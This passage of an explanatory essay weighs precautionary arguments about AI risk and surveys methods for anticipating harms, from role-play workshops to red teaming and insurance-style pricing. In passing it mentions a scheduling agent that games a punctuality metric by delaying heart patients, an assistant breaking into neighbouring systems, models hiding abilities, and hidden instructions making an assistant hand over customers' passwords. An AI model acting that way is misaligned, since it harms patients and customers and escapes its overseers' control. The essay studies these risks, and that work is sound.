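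The Encyclopedia replies to Sunstein that the paralysis depends on two assumptions. The first is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, but most versions mention only serious harm. The second is that acting and not acting are about equally risky, but past cases such as asbestos suggest that they usually aren't. This reply seems right, but it requires advocates of caution to show that the risks are unequal in the case at hand, which a general preference for safety doesn't do.

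De Luca-Baratta, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Social Robots, and the Mitigation of Risk*, proposes that when nobody can calculate the probabilities but at least one possible outcome is grave, we should minimise the risk of that outcome. The rule works well for someone on a roof at 3 a.m., in thick fog, deciding whether to throw a brick off. It is less clear how the rule settles De Luca-Baratta's own example of self-driving cars. Designers could program a car to sacrifice its passenger when that would save more pedestrians, but fewer people might then buy such cars, and more would die in ordinary crashes. Many people could die under either design, and nobody knows which would be worse.

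### Possibilities that nobody has listed

All these calculations require someone to have identified the possible disaster first. The hospital with the scheduling agent could not have done them for its heart patients, because nobody there had thought of the problem. The argument is therefore harder to extend to harms nobody has thought of than to harms that seem unlikely.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study how people should make decisions when they may have overlooked something relevant. One of their examples is set in Australia in the 1920s, where a cactus called the prickly pear was spreading fast. An imaginary conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus or keep digging the plants up by hand. The conservationist considers only two outcomes of releasing the moth, that it eats the cactus or that it doesn't and the money is wasted, and overlooks the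 possibility that it might also eat native plants and become a pest itself. In the real case, the moth destroyed the cactus without causing such harm, but other imported species had worse results.

Realising that the moth might become a pest would be awareness growth, which means recognising a possibility you had not considered. Sometimes the possibility is new. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat may have thought only about whether the rent will go up, and then realise that the landlord could sell. At other times you divide a possibility you already knew about into more specific ones, as when the tenant realises that buying could turn out well or badly depending on interest rates.

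A planner can prepare for awareness growth by adding a line for "something else", which philosophers call a "catch-all". They disagree about whether catch-alls make sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can conceive of *all* the other ways the world might be, and prefer a more modest catch-all that stands only for the possibilities a person suspects they have missed. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that awareness growth consists in getting better at telling possibilities apart, that standard probability theory can handle it, and that catch-alls are not defective. A developer can add a line to its table on either view, so it does not need to settle the disagreement.

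An expected-value calculation can include a catch-all for unlisted outcomes, but it is hard to know what value to give it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. The outcomes it has listed are worth 10 on average, compared with 0 for not releasing the model, and it gives the catch-all a probability of 5%. If the unlisted outcomes are worth −100 on average, releasing the model is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the company should go ahead. If they are worth −300, releasing it is worth −5.5, and the company should not. The company can't tell from its list which figure is closer, and the 5% is also a guess, so the expected value mostly reflects what the company guessed.

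Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic. They think that people who suspect they have missed something can still maximise expected utility, using judgment and past experience to estimate figures for the catch-all. Their main example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan under every listed outcome and still reject it, because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have been harmful in the past. If the policymaker's preferences are consistent, an observer can work out from them how bad the unlisted outcomes must seem. But this method infers the figure from a decision somebody has already made, and a company that hasn't decided needs the figure first. Consistency alone doesn't determine that figure, since a timid executive and a reckless one could both be consistent.

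Their book does offer a more practical rule, which they call Awareness Reflection. If you expect that becoming aware of more possibilities would on balance make you more confident of something, you should be more confident of it now. (The rule doesn't apply if you expect something else, such as a mind-altering drug, to distort your thinking.) For example, a developer that has raised its estimate of the danger after studying each of its last five models, and fully expects to do so again after the sixth, should raise it today. A developer that has found its fears unfounded all five times, and expects the same again, should lower its estimate.

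Steele and Stefánsson also warn that discovering a new possibility can change the old estimates. Several economists and philosophers had proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities, so that if one was twice as likely as another before the discovery, it still is afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson accept this only when the discovery has no bearing on those possibilities. When the hospital finds out that its agent delays heart patients to stay on time, it should worry more that the agent leaves too little time for cleaning between operations, but it has no new reason to worry about leaked records.

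A sceptic may reasonably want to hear about a specific danger before agreeing to precautions. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why this is hard to provide for AI far beyond human ability. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. Nielsen compares the atomic bomb, in which two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, destroy a city when they come together in the right way. A few decades before the bomb was built, almost nobody suspected this was possible. Even during its development, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, insisted that it would never go off.

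Leahy's mistake gives us good reason to distrust an expert's sense of what is impossible, but little reason to fear any particular thing that nobody can describe. Most things that nobody in 1900 could describe did not lead to the destruction of cities.

### Anyone can imagine the opposite

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) examines what people can properly conclude from a bare possibility. He was writing about nanotechnology, which at the time inspired both hopes of curing cancer and fears of machines that would replace the human race. He calls this pattern of reasoning a "mere possibility argument": A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A. Enthusiasts use the same pattern to argue for doing A when B would be good.

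Such arguments are sometimes sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. Yampolskiy's assumption holds here, since the visitor loses nothing by being careful.

Most cases are harder, because people can invent mere possibilities without end. Almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson proposes two tests to exclude useless possibilities.

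One test is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. Critics feared that armies would use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Hansson replies that governments could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The other test is to ask whether the harm is just as likely without the technology. Some people worried that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful invention that the rich get first.

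The programming assistant illustrates both results. Its customers might become too dependent on one supplier, but ordinary software carries the same risk, so this is a poor reason to be especially careful with AI. The assistant might also break into a neighbouring system to finish a job. Ordinary software won't do that, and it is hard to think of an equally plausible benefit from the same behaviour.

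Unlisted harms do poorly on the test of opposite effects, because there may be unlisted benefits too. Steele and Stefánsson themselves mention surprises of both kinds. Early industrialists did not foresee that they would warm the climate, and when scientists first sent messages between computers in the late 1960s, few people foresaw that people would carry most of human knowledge in their pockets. If a company can say only that its model might do terrible harm that nobody has imagined, a rival can answer that the model might also have great benefits that nobody has imagined.

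Some feature of the situation has to break the tie, and irreversibility is probably the best candidate. People who miss a benefit this year can usually get it later, unless they die in the meantime, but a disaster that ends civilisation can't be made up for later. Hansson also lists some signs of serious uncertainty about a technology's consequences: it is new, its effects have no limit in space or time, and it interferes with complex systems that are in balance. An agent that can copy itself across the internet shows at least the first two signs, while a new spelling checker shows almost none.

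### Giving fear more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of their own existence. He proposed a "heuristic of fear", under which people should decide in advance to give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones.

Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock them later because things had not turned out so badly. He has a point, because a warning that people heed will often look mistaken afterwards. But a warning that was wrong will look mistaken too, and Jonas's defence gives no way to tell the two apart.

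Critics object that regularly discounting good news will distort a person's beliefs. Others reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that scientists should keep weighing the evidence evenly and only the officials who act on it should lean towards caution. Even for officials, the rule can count the size of a disaster twice, because the calculation already includes it as *L*. Suppose the best estimate of the chance is 0.5%, but an official treats it as 1.5% because the disaster would be so bad. The official then takes a precaution that costs 2 because it seems to save 3.75 on average, when it really saves 1.25.

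Jonas's rule makes more sense when there is no best estimate. If experts' figures run from 0.1% to 3% and nobody can say who is right, an official who has to choose a figure can reasonably choose one from the upper part of the range when the loss would be permanent.

### Gardiner's conditions

The precautionary principle became famous through the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread produced a stronger version, which requires precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

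If AI companies had to satisfy the Wingspread version, they would need to say what counts as proof. A company can produce evidence that its model will not cause a harm on the list, but nobody can prove the absence of harms nobody has thought of. The Rio version is less demanding. Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial, because everybody already agrees that absolute proof is unnecessary. The Encyclopedia questions this, citing many cases in which people used the lack of proof as an argument against acting.

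In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version between the trivial and the absurd. Gardiner started from maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is far too timid. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, giving up a possible 8 to avoid losing 1. Gardiner therefore took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, added a fourth about realism, and defended maximin only where all four hold:

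- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or only very unreliably.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

Gardiner thinks these conditions hold for buying insurance, and that the debate over climate change is largely about whether they hold there too. For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. It holds when the makers of the programming assistant issue passwords that expire, because they give up almost nothing by doing so. It does not hold for a ban on advanced AI, at least for anyone who hopes AI will cure their disease. Supporters of a ban could reply that no gain can make up for human extinction. They may be right, but then they are relying on a view about values as well as on uncertainty.

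Maximin also has a surprising flaw as a rule for precautions. Most precautions can fail, and this one only halves the chance of disaster. There are three possible situations, with these results:

| | No disaster either way | The precaution prevents a disaster | Disaster either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −2 | −2 | −502 |
| Do without | 0 | −500 | −500 |

The worst outcome with the precaution is a loss of 502, because the company pays for it and suffers the disaster anyway. Without the precaution the worst loss is 500, so under maximin the company should go without. The Encyclopedia gives a similar example from Hansson, in which maximin rules out a treatment that might save a dying lake. Gardiner's conditions avoid this absurd result because they require the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum. His principle therefore covers only precautions that remove the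 danger, which few AI safeguards do.

The minimax regret rule does better here. Regret is how much worse off you are than if you had made the best choice for the situation, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 2 for a company that takes the precaution, which is the amount it spent, and 498 for a company that goes without. This is very close to the original argument about unequal mistakes, and it requires no probabilities. Because it doesn't use probabilities, though, the rule does not distinguish a plausible disaster from a silly one, so it still needs Gardiner's fourth condition.

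Not everyone accepts Gardiner's principle. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 paper in the Review Journal of Political Philosophy, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices on a single scale from weak to strong. However, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, find that a growing number of philosophers defend a precautionary principle for possible catastrophes, and trace the idea to Gardiner.

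The calculation is for a single party that bears all the costs, but a developer pays for its own safeguards while strangers bear most of the harm. If the company would lose only 10 of the 500 itself, the precaution is worth taking for the company only when disaster is more than 40% likely, instead of 0.8%. The philosopher Simon Caney makes a similar complaint about climate change, where the people who take the risk get nearly all the benefits and the poor are the most exposed. This is a further reason for precaution, through regulation or liability, since a company that calculates its own losses correctly will still spend too little on safety.

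### Tiny chances of enormous harms

Even a minute chance of a loss passes the test if the loss is large enough. Yampolskiy welcomes this, saying in Conn's article on No. 21 that a small probability of existential risk becomes very important once you multiply it by everyone it would affect. In the same article, the philosopher Patrick Lin sees it as a defect. He imagines a global catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001% and warns that such large numbers will "break the formula every time".

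On Lin's own figures, the argument calls for a sum that is large for so remote a risk, but that a large country could afford. A chance of one in 100 million of killing eight billion people comes to 80 expected deaths, so a government that will spend $10 million to prevent one death should spend up to $800 million to remove the risk. The argument becomes much harder to accept when people count future generations. If a thousand trillion people would otherwise live, the same chance comes to 10 million expected deaths, and the government should be willing to spend $100 trillion, or most of a year's output of the world economy. The sum rises further if the assumed future population is larger.

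Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised sum until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the wallet.

The simplest defence is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million, but the result depends on how people divide up the risks. Ten thousand separate ways for a system to fail, each with a chance of one in two million, together give about a 0.5% chance of failure, yet a company that looked at them one by one would ignore them all.

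Considering what supports the possibility, as Gardiner's fourth condition requires, works better. The Encyclopedia describes the philosopher David Resnik's proposal to judge a threat's plausibility by scientific standards such as precedent, analogy and fit with other knowledge. The mugger's promise meets none of these standards. It also fails Hansson's test, because for all Pascal knows, the mugger will reward him only if he keeps his wallet.

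Lin's objection is therefore strongest against people whose case rests on the chance not being zero. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Conn that he was "quite certain it's not zero", but the chance of the meteorite isn't zero either. Selman asked only for part of the research community to work on the problem, which limits the resources needed. A developer has much better grounds for worrying that its next model will exceed the limits of the last one, because models have done so repeatedly.

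### The version that survives

The objections leave a narrower argument, which a developer has to make for one precaution at a time:

1. There is specific evidence that a system could exceed the limit its developer has in mind, such as a record of earlier systems doing so.
2. If it did, it could cause severe harm that would be hard to reverse.
3. A particular precaution would make such harm appreciably less likely or less severe.
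4. The full cost of the precaution, including the benefits it delays and the dangers it creates, is less than the harm it would prevent on average.
5. Therefore, the developer should take the precaution, even if nobody will probably ever need it.

The argument from unequal costs supports the rule that safety should not depend on an assumed limit to an AI's capabilities, at least where following the rule costs little. It does not support designing everything for a maximally capable AI. For the programming assistant, expiring passwords might cost 0.1 and be worth having if the chance of disaster is above 0.04%, and few people would dispute that it is. Taking the assistant off the market might cost 200. Even if that removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%, and to believe that, the company would need direct evidence of danger beyond this argument. If the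 possible loss were a hundred times larger, the threshold for withdrawing the assistant would fall to 0.4%, so people who disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be will also disagree about drastic measures.

Harms that nobody has listed matter mainly as a reason to prefer precautions that work against many kinds of trouble. Suppose the company can name one disaster, with a loss of 500 and a chance of 0.5%. A precaution that costs 2 and halves that chance is not worth buying, because it breaks even only when the chance is 0.8%. But if the precaution is a reliable way to shut the assistant down, it should also help against disasters that aren't on the list. If it halves the chance of those too, and they would cause about the same loss, the company only has to believe that together they add another 0.3 percentage points. That is much easier to judge than estimating the chance of unknown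 disasters from nothing. A filter that blocks requests for one known kind of computer virus would not have this added benefit.

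## Methods for imagining risks in advance

Broad precautions help against disasters that nobody has foreseen, but a developer can also try to foresee more of them. Imagination-based anticipation means imagining possible harms that past data and current tests do not show, in order to design against them. People have tried this on AI with methods as varied as television plots and insurance mathematics.

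### Failures of imagination

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began requiring researchers to say in their papers how their work might do harm. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines how researchers handled this requirement in 35 of the accepted papers. It is an early statement of the problem of anticipating harms for people who design AI.

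The paper's title comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that forecasts go wrong in two ways. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster cannot believe that something new is possible. Someone who relies on an assumed ceiling on AI capabilities may be making this mistake. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster's picture of the future is too sparse to include what will matter. The hospital whose scheduling agent kept delaying heart patients made this second mistake. It expected the agent to work but had not imagined what "working" would mean for people whose operations overrun.

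Boyarskaya and colleagues thought failures of nerve had become the smaller worry, because researchers had come to see almost every problem as solvable with AI. The 2022 forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal suggest that they underestimated the risk of such failures.

The impact statements were often poor. Some authors took "harm" to mean war or mass disaster, and others left misuse for engineers and users to worry about. Authors writing about theory suggested that it has no effects to discuss. One paper said that a failure of its method would have no "negative ethical or societal consequences". In the better statements, authors admitted uncertainty, considered several groups of people, and asked whether their own safeguards might backfire.

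Boyarskaya and colleagues want designers to think about harm in context by asking who is affected, including people who neither build nor use the system, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. Designers should also ask what people can do with the system, how much control each group has, and when, how and why a harm would happen. A general checklist tends to miss such things. For example, developers built software to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and other people later used it to predict suicidal intent.

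These are good questions, but the paper deliberately offers no procedure for answering them. The impact statements also came too late, because researchers write a paper when most of the work is done. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's "dilemma of control" on this point: nobody can see what needs changing in a technology until changing it has become expensive. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

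### Role-play in engineering teams

Google tried to anticipate ethical problems while its products were still plans or prototypes. Between 2019 and 2025 it held more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops with about 1,000 participants, according to *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026). The workshops are a form of anticipatory ethics, the study of a technology's possible ethical problems before they arise, with the aim of changing its design.

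Before each workshop, the facilitators talk to someone on the team about the project. They then write a "technomoral scenario", a story about a future in which the team's technology has caused ethical trouble. The story is set five or ten years ahead and ends on a cliffhanger, according to an earlier paper, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023).

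The workshop lasts one or two days. Engineers play users, regulators, attackers and members of affected communities, and argue in small groups. They also study a list of types of harm and brainstorm specific ways their product could cause them. Then they discuss which values conflict and whose interests are at stake. At the end they write "responsibility objectives", which are promises to carry out investigations, design changes or reviews. The team puts these in its ordinary planning documents, next to its targets for speed and sales. A team may even drop a goal.

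This kind of role-play would have had a fair chance of finding the hospital's problem. An engineer playing a heart patient would soon ask why the operation had been rescheduled again, even if the punctuality chart looked good.

Putting the objectives into planning documents is a sensible way to avoid producing lists that no designer acts on, but it is hard to tell how well it works. Lange and colleagues, some of whom developed and ran the program, report no formal measures of its results. Facilitators checked whether teams had met their objectives when they could, but did not collect the answers systematically, so it is not known how many of the 70 workshops changed a product.

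The paper is more informative about how workshops fail, describing 24 ways under five headings. Engineers may dismiss a scenario as irrelevant to their real work, or dismiss facilitators who don't understand the technology. Senior people may do most of the talking, so the group settles on shallow agreement and juniors keep their doubts to themselves. These failures occurred among teams that had volunteered. There are no data on teams that declined, which may well have needed the workshops most.

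Colleagues also tend to share assumptions, and an engineer playing a regulator is likely to keep thinking like an engineer. Inviting an actual regulator would help more than having the engineer play the role better.

### Writing bad futures

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, teaches people to imagine harms by making up stories. In the university's *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, she says that many ethical problems in technology are unintentional, because people who care about ethics still don't see the potential harms. Scientists have objected that they can't be expected to know what bad things might happen. In an essay for How We Get To Next, Fiesler replies that this is why they should practise speculating.

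The best-known exercise is the "Black Mirror Writers Room", which Klassen and Fiesler describe in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*. Students act as writers for *Black Mirror*, a television series in which each episode follows some technology to a disturbing conclusion. They start from an existing technology and invent an episode about the harm it could lead to, which the class can then discuss. Dozens of instructors have used the exercise in both technical computing and ethics courses. Fiesler also assigns films such as *Minority Report* and short stories by Cory Doctorow.

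Fiesler's essay *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist* recommends speculation to professionals who design, deploy and regulate technology, and compares it to the way lawyers learn to spot issues. Law students get an invented story, for example about a dog, a ladder and a careless neighbour, and have to find every legal problem in it. They will never see that exact case, but the practice makes them better at noticing problems.

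Fiesler does not treat the stories as forecasts. Boing Boing (2018) quotes Fiesler as saying we shouldn't design regulation for technology that may never arrive, and that nobody needs to legislate yet for a robot's right to own property. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario* similarly distinguishes anticipation, meaning disciplined preparation for a range of possible futures, from planning for one particular emergency.

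The obvious weakness is that people who have watched *Black Mirror* will imitate it. A television episode needs a sympathetic victim, a crisis and a twist, and plenty of real harms have none of these. For example, a computer that moves some patients down a waiting list, a few days at a time, could harm them without producing enough drama for an episode. Teachers could correct for this by asking for a boring disaster, or by banning any plot that someone in the room has already seen.

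Stories also have to reach someone with the power to act on them. Students mostly lack that power, and people whose job is to foresee harm may lack it too. According to an opinion piece in Design Observer (2026), companies often treat researchers hired to identify ethical risks as obstacles once their findings slow a release. The piece adds that new surveillance and exclusion tend to repeat old patterns, which people who have lived through them recognise. If so, companies that leave these people out lose some of the best foresight available.

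### Testing without a list

Stories take little effort to produce, partly because nobody has to check them against a real system. Red teams attack a real system, usually with a particular harm in mind. In an experiment by the research organisation RAND, for example, teams of researchers posed as terrorists and planned biological attacks, and the organisers found that using a language model made little difference. In open-ended red teaming, the examiners look for any new kind of harm, not only listed ones.

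Anthropic's 2022 paper on red teaming shows how this can work with a chatbot. The company recruited 324 members of the public and asked them to get an AI assistant to say something harmful, on any subject they liked. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the participant continued from the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success at the end. This produced nearly 39,000 conversations. The researchers did not set categories of harm in advance, but grouped the conversations by similarity to see what kinds had turned up.

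Testing an agent requires a different set-up, because an agent can do harm without saying anything objectionable. The hospital could give testers a copy of the scheduler and a few thousand invented patients, and let them run a simulated year. The testers would need permission to look at everything that changed, including who waited longest, not just the scores the developer chose. They would also need someone obliged to read their report. The scores given to companies' safety frameworks suggest that few developers have promised anything like this.

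Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that open-ended testing is limited by the testers' imagination: the prompts they think of, the environments they build and the hazards they already expect. Adding more testers doesn't necessarily help. In Anthropic's experiment, about 50 of the participants made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the attacks were much less varied than one would expect from a crowd that size. Carpenter and colleagues add that a model may conceal some of its abilities, so even an imaginative tester may miss them. Tests are also usually short. A two-day trial of the scheduler would show a few postponed operations, which would look normal because every hospital postpones some.

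### Six agents and a futures wheel

AI can supply more ideas when human testers run out. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, automated the futures wheel, a pen-and-paper brainstorming method from the early 1970s. You write an event in the middle of the page, ask what would happen next, and write the answers around it as first-order consequences. You then ask the same question about each answer to get second-order consequences, and continue outwards.

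The researchers gave six AI agents a short description of a product. All six ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini, but each had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were bad. The agents worked separately through three rounds, and in the last they looked for systemic consequences, meaning effects on markets, public health, rights or society at large. Each agent then sorted its own results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

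The team ran the system 30 times on each of four products: a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, a chatbot companion, a talking toy that answers children's questions about science, and an imaginary app for arranging assisted dying. In one chain of consequences for the griefbot, families start to include the avatar in daily conversation, relatives quarrel and sue each other over its misuse, and the lawsuits eventually overload the courts. Depending on the product, an average run produced between 86 and 110 consequences, which reduced to between 27 and 47 distinct risks.

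For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in their own futures wheels, some with AI help. Without help, the experts found between 7 and 17 risks per product and the laypeople between 14 and 20. With help, the experts found 23 to 32. Other experts, who didn't know where the risks came from, judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share was usually between 12% and 43%.

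That last comparison overstates the agents' advantage because their instructions included a definition of "systemic" much like the one the judges used. The 93% therefore partly measures how well a language model follows instructions. The judges also thought the humans' risks were more likely to happen. The agents' highest average score for novelty was 2.99 out of 5, for the griefbot. This was higher than the humans' score, but it does not suggest that the risks were very novel.

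The agents' lists also contained no environmental risks. Seven specialists who reviewed the three more speculative products added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. The agents had offered the vaguer "emotional intelligence development is impaired broadly". The specialists also rejected some entries because they applied to any AI product, and doubted that griefbots alone could cause society to collapse.

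Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to rearrange risks that people have already anticipated. Running the system more often doesn't solve this, because the number of new risks levelled off after about 20 runs. Six agents on one model may overlook the same risks, much like two teams of engineers with the same training. The researchers therefore recommend using agents to suggest a wide range of risks and people to judge them. The specialists found it easier to criticise a list than to write one from scratch, but a polished list of 47 risks may also lead a busy company to assume that the work is finished.

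### Dark speculation

The methods so far produce stories, transcripts or lists, and a company still has to decide which entries deserve money. Carpenter and colleagues propose sending each story to people who price risks for a living. They call the process "dark speculation", and they divide possible catastrophes into three classes:

- Observed events have already happened.
- Imagined events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for others to estimate their likelihood and cost.
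- Unimagined events are ones that nobody has thought of. The paper's label for them is *solus Deus scit*, or "God alone knows".

Analysts who use only past losses consider only observed events. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for assuming that the worst thing one remembers is the worst that can happen. Speculation moves events from the unimagined class to the imagined one before they happen. The model assumes that nobody ever forgets an imagined event, but in practice a report can be hard to find after its author leaves the company.

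The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares very large losses. The Treasury collects data from insurers under the program, and its 2024 request included a hypothetical attack. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, which a light wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east.

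Each insurer had to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers in the affected area. No such attack had ever happened, so there were no past claims to go by. But an insurer knows which buildings and workers it covers, so it can estimate its payout if it is given an exact place, quantity and wind direction.

Dark speculation would turn this into a routine for AI. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe and sends it to a community of underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost, and they also track real incidents. The agency combines their estimates for observed and imagined events, publishes the story and the result, and writes another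 story.

The writers and the underwriters are separate people because a writer's job is to make a disaster vivid, and people who have spent a month on a story will probably find it more plausible than they should. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can reply that the disaster would be very expensive but will almost certainly never happen. Carpenter and colleagues hope that this separation will restrain panic as well as complacency, but it won't if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers.

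### Pricing two imagined disasters

The paper starts from a standard insurance model of losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here *t* is the length of time, *X(t)* is the total loss over that time, and *N(t)* is the number of loss-causing events. *Z₁* is the loss from the first event, *Z₂* the loss from the second, and so on up to *Z_N(t)*. The model treats *N(t)* as a Poisson process, so events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and one event doesn't make another more likely. The sizes of the losses are independent of each other and of the number of events. If events arrive λ times a year and cause an average loss of ξ, the expected loss over *t* years is λ × ξ × *t*.

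Suppose an insurer covers the makers of the programming assistant. In the past five years it has paid ten claims totaling $20 million. That is an average of two claims a year at $2 million each, so the expected loss is $4 million a year.

Now a team of writers describes two events that have never happened. In one, a faulty update makes the assistant delete data and backups at hundreds of customers on the same night. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in a popular piece of free software, and every copy of the assistant that reads them hands over its customer's passwords. The underwriters put the update at once in 50 years and the attack at once in 200. The formula applies to each kind of event separately, and the insurer adds up the results:

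| Event | Times a year (λ) | Average loss, $ million (ξ) | Expected loss a year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures, from past claims | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Faulty update (imagined) | 0.02 | 300 | 6 |
| Hidden instructions (imagined) | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Total | 2.025 | | 15 |

The estimate is now almost four times as high. The standard deviation of a year's losses rises even more, from about $3 million to about $83 million if every ordinary claim costs exactly $2 million, so the insurer needs far larger reserves. Yet its records could easily look the same as before, because even if the underwriters' figures are right, there is an 88% chance that neither disaster will happen in five years. Until a disaster happened, an insurer that based its prices on past claims would probably look very well run.

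Staff at an insurer without a team of writers might still think of one or both events in casual conversation. The paper accounts for this with π, the probability that an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically will take an imagined risk into account. If π is 25% for each event, the analyst's estimate averages $4 million + 0.25 × $11 million = $6.75 million, which is less than half of $15 million.

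A story can also show a designer what to change. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one step where someone could have prevented or reduced the disaster. In the first story, that step is sending the update to everyone at once. If the company sent each update to a tenth of its customers and waited a day, the loss might fall from $300 million to $30 million, and the expected loss from $6 million a year to $0.6 million. The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than $5.4 million a year. A designer is much more likely to act on this estimate than on a warning about overreliance on AI.

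These estimates depend on the underwriters' probabilities, which there is little reason to trust yet. The Treasury's exercise mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost *if* it happened. Carpenter and colleagues add an estimate of how likely the attack is, which is harder to produce. If the underwriters made both disasters ten times too likely, the true expected loss would be $5.1 million a year, and the insurer that looked only at past claims, with its estimate of $4 million, would be much closer than the one that paid for stories. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero. It concludes that people who don't speculate underestimate the risk, but it reaches this conclusion by comparing them with the speculators rather than with what actually happens.

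Very large losses make this worse. If the writers add a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance per year adds $1 million to the estimate, but a one-in-10,000 chance adds $100 million, far more than everything else in the table. Nobody can reliably tell these two chances apart for an event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues warn against tightening the rules as far as possible just because an exercise has produced a story about the end of the world, but separating the writers from the underwriters doesn't provide evidence of how likely such an event is.

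The detail in the stories also makes the risk harder to estimate. Underwriters need to know where the bomb goes off to estimate the damage, but the chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. is almost zero. They have to estimate the chance of any attack like it instead, and somebody has to decide which attacks count. If the writers then produce a similar story about another corner, the insurer may count the same risk twice.

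Carpenter and colleagues list further problems. Real disasters often come in clusters, for example when attackers discover a new weakness and all use it in the same month. Writers may favour events that resemble ones they already know, or that make good drama. Cybersecurity specialists recommended a war novel, *Ghost Fleet*, to Carpenter's group, so familiar fiction influences this work too. More varied teams of writers would help with this. Published stories may give criminals ideas, and a misaligned AI that read them could choose a course its overseers had not written about. Keeping some stories secret would reduce this danger, but then fewer people could learn from them or check them.

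The agency also has no clear way to know when to stop commissioning stories. According to the paper, it should continue as long as the expected benefit of another story exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But the benefit depends mostly on what the story will reveal, which nobody knows until it is written. The paper proposes the method and models it mathematically but does not report a trial, and its authors say that the best way to find out whether dark speculation is useless is to try it.

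Even if the model works, it will miss some risks, because by design it covers only sudden, large losses and leaves out risks that build up gradually. It would miss the harm to the heart patients, for example, because the scheduling agent harms them one at a time.

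## How well imagined risks have matched events

Dark speculation has no track record yet, but people have imagined AI harms less formally for years, and we can now compare some of their warnings with what happened.

### Discriminatory machine learning

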